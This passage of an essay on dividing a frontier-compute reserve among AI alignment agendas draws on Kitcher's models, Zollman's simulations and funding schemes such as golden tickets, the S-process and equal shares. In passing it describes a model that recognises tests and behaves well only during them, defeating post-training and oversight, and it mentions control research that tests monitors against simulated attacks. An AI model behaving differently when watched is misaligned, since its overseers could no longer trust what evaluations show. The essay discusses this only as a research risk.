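Experts' opinion of the minority agenda is the same in every row, but its share depends on how quickly the mainstream agenda runs out of good uses for compute. Nobody has measured this for any alignment agenda. At c = 20, with the mainstream agenda still at 80 per cent, a minority agenda would deserve some compute even if experts gave it only a 1 per cent chance. At c = 40, it would need a chance of about 7 per cent.

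An allocator also doesn't have to find the exact optimum. At c = 20, giving the minority agenda just 8 units achieves about half of the possible gain, and giving it any amount up to 58 units is better than giving it nothing. An equal split gives 83 per cent, which is worse than the best split but better than backing only the favourite.

### Whether it works when the mainstream fails

In the illustration, the mainstream agenda is unworkable in 20 cases out of 100, and the minority agenda works in 10 of those 20. The minority agenda's 10 per cent chance of success is especially useful because it falls entirely within the cases where the mainstream agenda is unworkable. The table below keeps the odds at 80 and 10 per cent and c at 20, but varies the cases in which the minority agenda can work.

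| When the minority agenda can work | Best share | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Only when the mainstream agenda can't | 29 units | 85.4% |
| Independently of the mainstream agenda | 14 units | 80.0% |
| Only when the mainstream agenda can too | none | 79.5% |

If the two agendas are independent, the minority agenda works in only a tenth of the cases where the mainstream one fails, and the gain from funding it shrinks to half a percentage point. Kitcher assumed that the two methods could not both succeed, and said that dropping this assumption would give qualitatively similar conclusions. He is right that the minority agenda still gets a share, but nearly all the benefit of funding it disappears.

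So the allocator needs to know how likely the evaluators think an agenda is to work if the mainstream one fails, as well as their overall estimate. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its grant to the Alignment Project in February 2026. It wanted some research to stay useful if the leading methods fail on more capable systems, and argued that fundamental breakthroughs on the way to AGI might change which approaches are worth pursuing. In that case, it said, foundational and conceptual work uncorrelated with OpenAI's own research would be especially important.

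Different agendas can fail for the same reason. Post-training and scalable oversight are separate lines of research, but a model that recognised tests and behaved well only during them might defeat both. A second agenda that relies on the same tests would then be a poor backup, however many experts favoured it.

Agendas may also depend on each other, as the Manhattan Project's uranium plants did. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the mainstream agenda works alone and a 10 per cent chance that it works only if the minority agenda also succeeds. At c = 20, the best share for the minority agenda is 28 units instead of 29, and the chance of success is again about 85 per cent. The case for dividing the reserve therefore holds even if the agendas aren't rivals. But if mainstream research produces tools that the minority agenda can use, it may need less compute of its own.

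OpenAI meant its argument to apply to researchers outside the frontier companies. It puts much of its alignment effort into methods that scale with its models, and says that companies like it have no lasting advantage in many other kinds of research. A consolidated project couldn't count on outsiders to pursue the alternatives, at least those that need frontier models, and would have to run that work on compute from its own reserve.

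Conceptual work may not need much compute, though. If c is 5 for the minority agenda and 20 for the mainstream one, the best share for the minority agenda is about 17 units, and the chance of success rises to 88 per cent. If the minority agenda gets only 8 units, the chance is still 87 per cent. A theoretical agenda that needs little compute can therefore deserve a smaller share than one that needs a lot, and still be a better use of compute.

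### If the experts have the odds wrong

Kitcher imagines a ruler who assigns the scientists and always judges the merits of theories correctly. Nobody who allocates compute can do that, and the figures of 80 and 10 per cent would come from people who may share training and employers.

Uncertainty about the odds does not by itself justify giving the minority agenda more compute. In this model the chance of success depends only on the average of the possible odds, so odds equally likely to be 5 or 15 per cent lead to the same split as odds known to be 10 per cent. A consistent bias in the estimates does matter. Suppose the evaluators have underrated the minority agenda, and the true odds are 60 per cent for the mainstream and 30 for the minority. At c = 20, giving the minority agenda its 29 units raises the chance of success from 60 to 81 per cent. If they have overrated it, and the true odds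 are 90 per cent and zero, the same allocation lowers the chance from 89 to 87 per cent.

Overestimating the agenda's chances therefore does little harm when returns diminish quickly, but it does significant harm when they diminish slowly. At c = 40, the project would lose about 8 percentage points by giving 29 units to a hopeless agenda.

The gain from protecting a doubtful agenda comes from having one serious alternative, so it doesn't justify funding every proposal that might be underrated. Suppose the experts divide the 10 per cent chance they gave the minority agenda among ten agendas, at 1 per cent each. At c = 20, the best division of compute gives the ten about 11 units in total, barely more than one each, and raises the chance of success by only about 0.1 percentage points. A project could reasonably protect one or two doubtful agendas and refuse the rest, provided it had some basis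 for telling them apart.

### Would researchers spread out by themselves?

If researchers naturally divided themselves among agendas, the allocator could let compute follow them. Kitcher thought ambition might lead them to do so. Suppose his chemists want only to win a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. As a method becomes crowded, each person's chance falls and some switch to the other method. Under favourable conditions they settle in proportion to the methods' prospects, which would put about 11 people in 100 on the minority agenda in the illustration.

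The numbers here don't meet his conditions. Suppose each of the 100 units belongs to one ambitious researcher, and c is 20. If all of them work on the mainstream agenda, each has a 0.79 per cent chance of the prize, while one who switched alone would have a 0.49 per cent chance. So nobody switches, although the project would gain if 29 of them did. Kitcher points out that when a method needs a critical mass, it helps to have laboratory heads who can bring a whole group with them when they switch. A programme director with 20 units could do the same in a consolidated project.

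Researchers who start out divided may not stay that way for long. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this in simulations published in 2007 and 2010, and *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) later repeated them. Up to ten simulated doctors choose between an old treatment that works 50 per cent of the time and a new one that works 50.1 per cent of the time, but they don't know whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. Each round, every doctor uses her preferred treatment 1,000 times, sees the results of the doctors she is connected to, and updates her beliefs by the rules of probability.

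If every doctor sees an unlucky run of results for the new treatment, they may all go back to the old one, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. In Zollman's simulations, doctors arranged in a ring, who each saw only two neighbours' results, settled on the better treatment more often than doctors who saw everyone's results, but they took longer. Making the doctors more stubborn had a similar effect. He concluded that a community needs disagreement to last for a while and then end, because doctors who were both stubborn and poorly informed never agreed.

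An agenda that loses its compute stops producing results, and the lack of results then seems to confirm that the allocator was right to cut it.

Rosenstock and colleagues ran the simulations with a much wider range of parameter values and found that hiding results helped only when the problem was hard, with few researchers, little data per round and nearly equal treatments. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. With 100 doctors and the original treatments, the ring found the better treatment in every run and the fully connected group found it in 99.12 per cent of runs. However, the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

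Zollman's main historical example, research on stomach ulcers, is also disputed. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 people. By the usual account, his study persuaded researchers to drop, for decades, the correct theory that bacteria cause most ulcers. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had already abandoned the theory. They suspect that real cases of too much communication harming science will be hard to find.

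The need for temporary disagreement has held up better. Rosenstock and colleagues found this need in all the models they discussed, and suggested that researchers should share everything while some of them keep testing the less promising option. Zollman (2025), reviewing the field in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, agrees that variety helps with difficult problems and does little for easy ones. He adds that individuals tend to explore too little because exploring is a public good, since the explorer bears the loss from a probable failure while everyone shares the benefit of a success.

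Protected compute fits that advice well, because it keeps an agenda producing evidence without hiding anyone's results. It is probably more valuable for agendas such as agent foundations than for post-training, where researchers can make thousands of scored attempts that each take little compute, so the problem is relatively easy. That may be why crowding did so little harm in the Anthropic experiment. This difference is also a reason to be cautious about letting teams merge when one direction looks promising, as Hastings-Woodhouse would allow, since an early run of good results could be luck.

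### When concentration wins

Everything so far assumes that the first few units an agenda receives are its most productive. This may be badly wrong for research on frontier models, because researchers learn nothing from half a training run. Suppose each agenda must use 25 units on a large model before it can produce any results, and c = 20 applies only to compute beyond that minimum. Giving the minority agenda 29 units now lowers the chance of success from 78 per cent to 74, because nearly all of its share goes toward reaching the minimum. Dividing the reserve stops being worthwhile once the minimum exceeds about 18 units.

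Kitcher reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that returns grow slowly at first, speed up after a critical mass, and then level off. The group should pursue both methods if less than half the workforce is enough to exploit either one fully, but should put everyone on the likelier method if one could use the whole workforce. An allocator who gives a large experimental agenda a token 5 units may therefore be making the worst choice. It would be better to let the agenda save its units until it has enough for a proper experiment, or to refuse it.

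A closer deadline also reduces the minority agenda's share. Suppose c is 80 unit-years, where a unit-year is one unit of compute used for a year, and the reserve stays at 100 units. With four years left, the project has 400 unit-years to allocate, and the minority agenda should get 29 units a year. With two years left, it should get 8 units a year, and with less than about 20 months left, it should get none. Two allocators who agree about every agenda's merits could still divide the reserve very differently if they disagree about when dangerous systems will arrive.

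In Kitcher's separate model of rival theories, heavily one-sided odds can also favour concentration, although he discusses only theories with nearly even support. The community scores 1 if everyone has worked on the true theory and −1 if everyone has worked on the false one. If it divides its effort, it scores less than 1 when that settles which theory is true, and zero when it doesn't. Suppose settling the question this way scores 0.8 and has a 90 per cent chance of happening, so that dividing has an expected score of 0.72. Putting everyone on the more probable theory has an expected score of only 0.02 if the odds are 51 to 49, but 0.78 if they are eight to one, as in the illustration.

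A project that trusted a false theory of alignment might deploy a dangerous system, which is much worse than wasting some research. If that mistake counts as −10 instead of −1, backing a favourite with eight-to-one odds of being right has an expected score of −0.22, and dividing the effort scores much better.

Most doubted ideas are doubted for good reason. People remember du Toit because the continents do move, and they forget the many stubborn scientists who were wrong. Priestley's persistence did little harm to chemistry, since he needed only his own time and laboratory. But giving 29 units of frontier compute to a mistaken agenda would take them away from research that might have worked.

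Finally, Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. Chemists can check a proposed structure, but nobody has a reliable test for whether a very capable system is aligned. A doubted agenda is worth protecting only if the project can discover that the mainstream method has failed. Suppose the project gives the minority agenda its 29 units at c = 20, but the leaders cannot tell whether it succeeded, so they will use the mainstream method whatever happens. Before any results are in, the project's chance of success is 78 per cent, slightly lower than if it gave the minority agenda nothing.

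## Rules by which a minority agenda can qualify

A project that wants to protect one or two doubtful agendas needs a rule for choosing them, because any researcher who loses a competition can claim that the experts underrated the idea. The rule must be able to admit an agenda that lacks majority support while excluding most work that experts reject for good reason. Science funders and philanthropists have tried a few such rules, mostly with far less money than frontier compute would cost.

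### One enthusiastic reviewer

The simplest rule lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the others would reject. The Villum Foundation, which supports science and engineering in Denmark, has run a programme on this principle since 2017. According to the foundation's *Villum Experiment 2025*, the programme is for ideas that have a limited chance of succeeding but great potential if they do. Each reviewer gets one "decisive vote", which other funders call a wildcard or golden ticket.

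According to Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process*, applicants submit proposals without their names, and three of the 21 reviewers rate each one for originality, impact and suitability for the programme. The reviewers have no ties to Danish research institutions and never meet, so they can't talk each other out of an unusual choice. The foundation ranks proposals by score but gives priority to those with a decisive vote, all of which it tries to fund. Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment* reports a round of 51 grants, so 21 decisive votes could decide about two fifths of the grants in a round that size.

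The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder independent of the carmaker, gave its jurors a similar wildcard between 2013 and 2020, but they met to discuss the proposals. Walsweer's *Give Chance a Chance* reports that eight jurors directly approved 17 proposals in the 2017 round, only one of them through a wildcard. *The experimental research funder's handbook*, by Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues, says jurors used the card in only a few cases and mostly decided by consensus.

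The timing of the vote may explain this. Feliciani's *Wildcard in the review panel* points out that reviewers who vote before hearing their colleagues may waste their wildcard on a proposal that would have won anyway. Reviewers who vote after the discussion can avoid this, but may not want to risk their reputation on an idea that everyone else has just dismissed. A project could reduce both problems by showing reviewers a provisional list of winners, without individual scores, and then collecting the wildcard votes in secret.

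There is little evidence on whether champions choose well. Science|Business reported that Villum found a sizeable proportion of its successful grants would have lost under a consensus committee, but it gave no figure. That finding would show only that the rule changes who wins. Published research on the programme from Aarhus University mainly concerns its other features. *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025) analysed 2,041 applications for differences between men and women. In *Fun and less fun funding* (Kjær and Høg, 2023), grant holders described their research under the scheme as more fun than work on ordinary grants.

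The US National Science Foundation has planned a golden ticket of its own. Erwin Gianchandani, who leads its technology directorate, wanted to start with research close to the market, because it could take 15 to 20 years to learn whether the tickets had picked better basic research. As of October 2025, Feliciani knew of no public report on the plan's progress. An alignment project might not have time to evaluate wildcards. Few proposals in any round win only because of one, according to Feliciani, so a funder would need many years to collect enough cases.

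Golden tickets also need a size limit. If each of the 20 evaluators in the illustration could approve a 25-unit proposal, together they could commit 500 units from a reserve of 100. Limiting each ticket to 1 unit would cap the total at 20, but 1 unit might be enough for a first test of a theoretical idea and probably not for an experiment on a frontier model. The project could instead draw four evaluators by lot each year and give each a 5-unit ticket, though an agenda with one supporter would wait five years on average.

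Evaluators can't use a ticket to support a proposal they never see. If three of the 20 evaluators, picked at random, read each proposal, an agenda with only one supporter on the panel has a 15 per cent chance of reaching that person. With five supporters, the chance of reaching at least one is 60 per cent. Every evaluator should therefore see a short summary of every proposal before using a ticket. Villum's 2025 call first held a lottery to decide who could submit a full proposal, and a ticket can't help an idea eliminated at that stage.

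The rule helps an agenda with only one supporter, which the discretion of ARPA-E's programme directors did not seem to do. It also lets through a lot of bad work. If each of the 20 evaluators independently has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a particular worthless proposal for a brilliant one, the chance that at least one of them wants to champion it is 64 per cent. Evaluators could also trade tickets, each funding a friend of the other. Villum makes this difficult by using anonymous proposals and reviewers from abroad, but in a field as small as agent foundations, most reviewers would recognise the author from the idea.

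### Recommenders with their own budgets

The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports organisations that work on humanity's long-term survival, including many in AI safety. Its largest funder is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The fund's total had reached $152 million by 2025, and its listed grants for that year include $79,000 for the Agent Foundations Field Network.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes most of its recommendations through a procedure called the S-process. The *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement* describes how recommenders state the value of each additional dollar to each applicant. For instance, a recommender might assign a high value to the first dollar and steadily less to later ones, until more money would be useless. The funders similarly state how much they value letting each recommender direct another dollar.

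An algorithm then simulates the spending in small steps. In outline, each step finds the recommender the funder currently most wants to follow and gives money to the applicant that recommender values most, given what the applicant has already received. Everyone can see the result, discuss it, change their curves and run the simulation again.

Suppose the project divides 40 of the 100 units this way. It asks two of its 20 evaluators to act as recommenders and gives each of them 20 units. The two take turns assigning one unit at a time.

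| Recommender | Value of interpretability's first unit | Value of agent foundations' first unit |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10, falling steadily to zero at 60 units | 2, falling steadily to zero at 20 units |
| Ben | 6, falling steadily to zero at 60 units | 9, falling steadily to zero at 30 units |

Anna gives all her units to interpretability. Ben starts with agent foundations, but after 15 units he values another unit there no more than one for interpretability, so he divides the rest between them. Agent foundations ends up with about 17.5 units. If the project had averaged Anna's and Ben's values first and then looked for the best division, agent foundations would have received only about 8.5. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* says the process is meant to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that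 every recommender is willing to fund.

Recommenders can gain by exaggerating. If Ben claims that interpretability is worthless, he can leave Anna to fund it and put all 20 of his units into agent foundations. Discussion makes this easier to notice, since Anna can ask why he scored a respected agenda at zero. The funder's power is harder to limit. If the project's leaders trusted Anna more and gave her 30 units and Ben 10, agent foundations would get 10, and if they stopped trusting Ben, it would get nothing. The fund's donors also keep the right to make grants that the process did not endorse. That is reasonable when the money is their own, but project leaders with the same right could ignore the result.

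Allocating compute in small steps also causes problems for large experiments. If an experiment produces nothing until it has 25 units, a recommender who truthfully reports that the first unit has no value by itself will never get the experiment started. The procedure would have to let recommenders request all 25 units in a single step.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also has a faster scheme, called speculation grants, in which individuals have their own budgets and can make grants outside the main process. The fund says it later adjusts each person's budget through a mechanism called impact futures. A project could similarly give more compute to evaluators whose earlier choices turned out well. But it would have to decide what counts as turning out well, and for alignment research that judgment could take years or repeat the majority's opinion.

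### The method of equal shares

Proportional voting gives every evaluator the same influence over the budget, so the project's leaders don't have to decide how much to trust each one. Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron (2020), in *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities*, set out the method of equal shares for participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which local projects their town should pay for. The method builds on an earlier rule for electing committees and was originally called Rule X (*The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting*, 2023).

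*An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) describes the method as voters forming coalitions to buy projects. Each voter starts with an equal share of the budget and approves some of the projects. The method drops any project that its supporters can't afford together. If the remaining projects all cost the same, it funds the one with the lowest cost per supporter and deducts the payments from those supporters' shares. If one supporter runs short, the others pay more. These steps repeat until no group of supporters can afford another project.

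In the illustration, each of the 20 evaluators controls 5 of the 100 units. Fifteen approve four mainstream projects, and the other five approve one minority project. Each project needs 25 units. If the allocator only counted approvals, the four mainstream projects would win by 15 votes to five and use up the reserve. Under equal shares, the units go to projects as follows.

| Purchase | Each supporter pays | Left to each of the 15 | Left to each of the 5 |
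|---|---|---|---|
| First mainstream project | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |
| Second mainstream project | 1.67 | 1.67 | 5 |
| Third mainstream project | 1.67 | 0 | 5 |
| Minority project | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The majority has three quarters of the votes and gets three projects, while the minority has a quarter and gets one. The fourth mainstream project loses because its supporters have already used their units on the other three.

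To have a claim to a project, a group needs enough members to pay for it. *An Adaptive and Verifiably Proportional Method for Participatory Budgeting* (2023) states this formally, as a condition that the group's share of the voters must be at least the project's share of the budget. In terms of the illustration,

supporters ≥ evaluators × cost ÷ budget

which gives 20 × 25 ÷ 100, or five. Four supporters could carry a request for only 20 units, and one supporter could carry 5. A single evaluator therefore has something like a golden ticket, except that spending it means giving up all influence over the rest of the reserve. This makes people less likely to use it carelessly.

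The method also avoids the splitting problem that arises when each agenda gets an equal share. If the supporters of the minority project split it into two projects of 12.5 units each, they would still have only 25 units to spend.

### One approval too many

If enough evaluators approve the same project to meet the threshold, the method guarantees only that a project approved by at least one of them will be funded. This may not be the project they all approved.

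Suppose the five minority supporters also approve one of the mainstream projects because they think it is good. All 20 evaluators then contribute 1.25 units each to it. The five have 3.75 units left each, 18.75 in total, which is too few to fund their own project. The other 15 fund two more mainstream projects and then have too few units for another. The result is three mainstream projects, no minority project and 25 unused units. If the AI project's staff gave the unused units to whichever remaining proposal had the most approvals, the fourth mainstream project would get them.

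Supporters of a minority agenda would soon learn to approve nothing else. That would protect their share, but the AI project would no longer learn what they think of other work. Peters and colleagues also allow voters to rate projects instead of just approving them, and deduct compute from each voter's share in proportion to the rating. If the five rated their own project 10 and the mainstream one 1, while the other 15 rated every mainstream project 10, the five would contribute only about 0.16 units each to the mainstream one. They would have 24.2 units left between them, enough for a slightly smaller version of their own project.

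Researchers are still working on these weaknesses. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (Papasotiropoulos, Pishbin and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that strict proportionality can give poor results. It proposes a version that lets voters overspend within limits, and examines another that can fund part of a project. In the example, partial funding could give the minority project up to 18.75 units, though that would be worthless if the experiment needed all 25. *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) extends stronger guarantees to voters who rate projects, including groups whose members agree only partly. A computer can quickly check whether an outcome meets these guarantees, so the losing side could have someone verify the result from the ballots.

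Verification wouldn't detect an agreement among an agenda's supporters to approve one another's projects without reading them, and any five of the 20 evaluators could use a quarter of the reserve on worthless research. The allocator would still need a test of basic competence before the vote. Five supporters would also have an incentive to request exactly 25 units even if the experiment needs only 15. Returning unused compute to their accounts for the following year would give them a reason to request less.

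### Earning a larger share

A project could start a doubtful agenda on a small share of compute and increase it as evidence came in, instead of counting supporters. Villum grants provide 1–2 million Danish kroner for up to two years. The Volkswagen scheme gave up to €120,000 for at most 18 months, and its jurors considered in advance how much could be learned if a proposal failed. That criterion would suit alignment research, where it is useful to learn that a method cannot work.

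Bendiscioli and colleagues note that venture capital funds often need only one enthusiastic partner to make an early investment, but look for consensus when a company needs more money. A project could do the same with compute, using the thresholds from equal shares. An agenda would need support from one evaluator for its first 5 units, two to reach 10, and five for a 25-unit experiment.

Before the first grant, the researchers and the allocator would write down what they expect to happen, set dated milestones, and name a result that would end the agenda's claim to compute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Predicting Progress* proposes having reviewers at US funding agencies forecast the success and impact of selected milestones. In a first trial, the forecasts would not affect decisions, and the organisers would compare the proposals the forecasts favoured with the ones the agency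 funded.

Applicants may choose milestones that they have almost reached or would reach even if their theory were wrong. Forecasts would help prevent this. The allocator should ask both supporters and sceptics how likely the milestone is if the agenda is sound, and how likely if it isn't. A milestone is useful only if those two probabilities are far apart.

Suppose evaluators give an agenda a 10 per cent chance of being sound, and think a sound agenda would reach its milestone on time in 60 per cent of cases and an unsound one in 20. If the researchers reach the milestone, the chance that the agenda is sound becomes

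(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2)

or 25 per cent. A second, independent success would raise it to 50. If they miss the first milestone, it falls to about 5 per cent. In the allocation model, with the mainstream agenda still at 80 per cent, that would be enough to justify some compute at c = 20 but not at c = 40.

One missed milestone shouldn't end an agenda by itself. With these numbers, a project that stopped at the first failure would abandon 40 per cent of sound agendas. If researchers had two independent attempts and needed one success, 84 per cent of sound agendas would survive, but so would 36 per cent of unsound ones. The project can accept keeping more unsound agendas when each one's share of compute is small.

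Both sides should also agree on the judges in advance. The allocator could publish a list of qualified people, let supporters and sceptics each strike off a few names, and draw three judges from the rest. Researchers have tried something similar with two rival theories of consciousness. The theories' supporters agreed on where their predictions differed, and a team committed to neither theory tested those predictions on 256 people. The results, published in 2025, contradicted some predictions of each theory, but neither side abandoned its theory. An alignment project should expect the same reaction, but the agreement would still be useful if it let the allocator stop funding an agenda without first persuading its supporters.

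### Whether theory can pass

An agent foundations researcher might promise to prove that a certain kind of agent keeps its goal when it rewrites its own code. This milestone is clear, and other mathematicians can check the proof. A proof that no such agent can keep its goal would be an equally clear reason to stop. The researcher could always switch to a different kind of agent instead of stopping, so the charter should treat a switch as a new application.

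Judging whether the theorem matters is much harder. Researchers can prove many results about agents that nobody could build, and a theory with no bearing on real systems might meet its milestones almost as often as a good one. If a sound theoretical agenda would succeed in 30 per cent of cases and an unsound one in 20 per cent, a success would raise the probability that an agenda is sound from 10 per cent to only about 14 per cent. The judges would have to examine the theorem's assumptions as well as its proof, and say which assumptions might hold for a large neural network.

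One possible test is to ask theorists for a prediction about a small trained model, one that researchers from other agendas would not expect. Some theorists could do this, but those who distrust evidence from today's models could reasonably refuse. If their distrust is justified, a failed prediction would prove little. Interpretability and AI control are easier to test, because their researchers can check whether a tool detects a deliberately planted fault or a monitor catches a simulated attack.

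A theoretical agenda should probably qualify for a small share on competence alone and need stronger evidence before it could expand. This limit would hold it back relatively little if it mostly needs people's time. An experimental agenda is a harder case if its evidence can come only from models that don't exist yet. The project could give it enough compute to keep a few researchers working and agree to reconsider the agenda when models reach a stated level of ability.

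### Renewal, withdrawal and appeal

Fixed terms would protect researchers from suddenly losing compute without giving them a permanent claim to it, provided the terms fit the research. Eighteen months may be enough for a first test of a monitoring method but too short for a programme in mathematics. The charter could tie the end of each term to a milestone date and require a decision on renewal at least six months earlier, so that the team doesn't break up while it waits.

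The allocator should need a stated cause to take compute back during a term. Causes would include misconduct, a result that both sides had agreed would end the agenda, and an emergency in which leaders need the chips. In every case the units should return to the reserve, so that the people training the next model gain nothing from a withdrawal. Leaders who take compute in an emergency could be required to return more than they took. If they took 8 units for a month, they might owe the agenda 10 units for a month afterwards.

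Refusals should come with written reasons, which could be as short as a paragraph naming the criterion the proposal failed and the evidence that would change the decision. The Volkswagen scheme gave rejected applicants no feedback, because it had so many applications and no written reviews, and it didn't let them resubmit the same proposal. Those applicants could still go to other funders, an option that researchers in a consolidated project would not have.

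Administrators can easily cut back duties to review proposals and explain decisions. In December 2025 the US National Science Foundation was due to lower the minimum number of reviews for a full proposal to two and stop requiring staff to justify having only two, according to the University of Utah's *Changes to NSF Peer Review Process*. The change was meant to reduce the workload and clear a backlog, and it may well have been sensible. But an AI project under deadline pressure would have the same reasons to drop its written explanations, and the researchers most harmed by that might have the fewest allies. Rules that protect minority agendas therefore belong in the project's charter, where staff can't alter them with a policy update.

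Researchers also need a way to appeal a refusal. The evaluators who refused a proposal would have to admit a mistake to reverse their decision, so a different body should hear the appeal. Its members shouldn't owe their positions to the allocator or hold shares of the reserve.

The appeal panel should not judge the whole proposal again. Two committees can easily disagree, as they did at NeurIPS, so the result of a full rehearing would depend largely on luck, and every losing team would want one. The panel could limit itself to questions it can answer more reliably, such as whether an evaluator hid a conflict of interest, the allocator misread an agreed milestone, or someone miscounted the votes. If it found a serious fault, it would order a new review by different people. A team appealing the loss of an existing share of compute could keep that share for up to three months, so that winning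 the appeal would still be worth something.

### Who chooses the evaluators

All these guarantees depend on who has a vote. A golden ticket can't help agent foundations if none of the 20 evaluators believes in that agenda, and the S-process can't help if the funder gives the agenda's supporters no budget. Equal shares is just as vulnerable, because leaders could weaken a minority by adding evaluators without changing the rule, and the result would still pass a computer check for proportionality. If they added ten evaluators from mainstream agendas, each of the 30 would control 3.3 units. The five minority supporters could then secure only 16.7 units, and a 25-unit project would need eight supporters.

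Drawing the evaluators by lot from all qualified researchers would prevent leaders from choosing them. Suppose a tenth of a large pool supports agent foundations. A random group of 20 has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one supporter, which is enough for a golden ticket, but only a 4 per cent chance of including at least five. Even if a quarter of the pool supported the agenda, the chance of including at least five supporters would be only 59 per cent.

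The project could remove this luck by letting everyone in the pool vote. With 200 researchers, each would control half a unit, and an agenda's 20 supporters could always approve a request for 10 units. Few researchers would read every proposal, so many would vote on reputation. A smaller group could check the proposals for competence before the vote and publish short, neutral summaries.

Applicants could also evaluate each other's proposals. The Volkswagen Foundation tried this alongside a traditional panel in 2024, on a call for research in the humanities and social sciences. *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation* explains that the foundation had committed to funding proposals selected by either method. The two methods produced different winners. Social Science Space's *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding* (2025) reports that applicants, panel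 members and staff worried that the reviewers might not have enough expertise. Reviewers also could not discuss the proposals, though this spared them the pressure to conform.

Stafford adds in *Distributed Peer Review* that no number of extra reviews would have produced a stable ranking, or even a consistent top ten. This may be because the reviewers valued different things, so there was no single order of merit to discover. If the same is true of alignment research, that favors proportional voting over averaged scores, because a proportional rule can fund agendas that different reviewers find promising without combining their views into one ranking.

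Under all of these methods, somebody still has to decide who is qualified or who may apply, and leaders of a merged project influence both when they hire. The charter could base eligibility on a public record, such as having published alignment research before joining the project, and let people outside the project vote. It could also fix the list of voters before anyone submitted a proposal, and delay any change to the criteria by a year. Leaders who wanted to exclude an agenda would then have to start early and do it openly. But if they were willing to hire nobody from that agenda for several years, no voting rule could protect it.

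### Weak work with a permanent claim

The opposite danger is that these rules protect bad research indefinitely. Five evaluators who always vote together can give the same project 25 units at every renewal. They may be former students of the project's founders, and the project's own researchers may vote alongside them. Members of a failed agenda also have the strongest reason to keep voting for it, because they have no other agenda to move to.

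Fixed terms alone won't stop an agenda from keeping its compute indefinitely if the same people decide on every renewal. A charter could bar evaluators from voting on projects that employ them, and require a project to win some new supporters for its second renewal. Researchers who have made progress should be able to persuade a few new people in five years. If they can't, their project could drop back to a small share of compute, and they could apply for more when they have new evidence.

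This would sometimes penalize a sound agenda for slow progress. The alternative, letting old agendas fill the reserve, would hurt minority agendas most, because a new idea needs unallocated units. If four established groups permanently held 25 units each, a fifth could never enter, however good its agenda was.

How strict the qualifying rules should be depends on what else the compute could achieve. In the allocation model, giving a large share to a hopeless agenda did serious harm only when returns diminished slowly, and a 5-unit first grant risks little whether they diminish slowly or quickly. The project can therefore be generous with first grants, as long as it refuses more compute to any agenda that has missed its milestones and found no new supporters.
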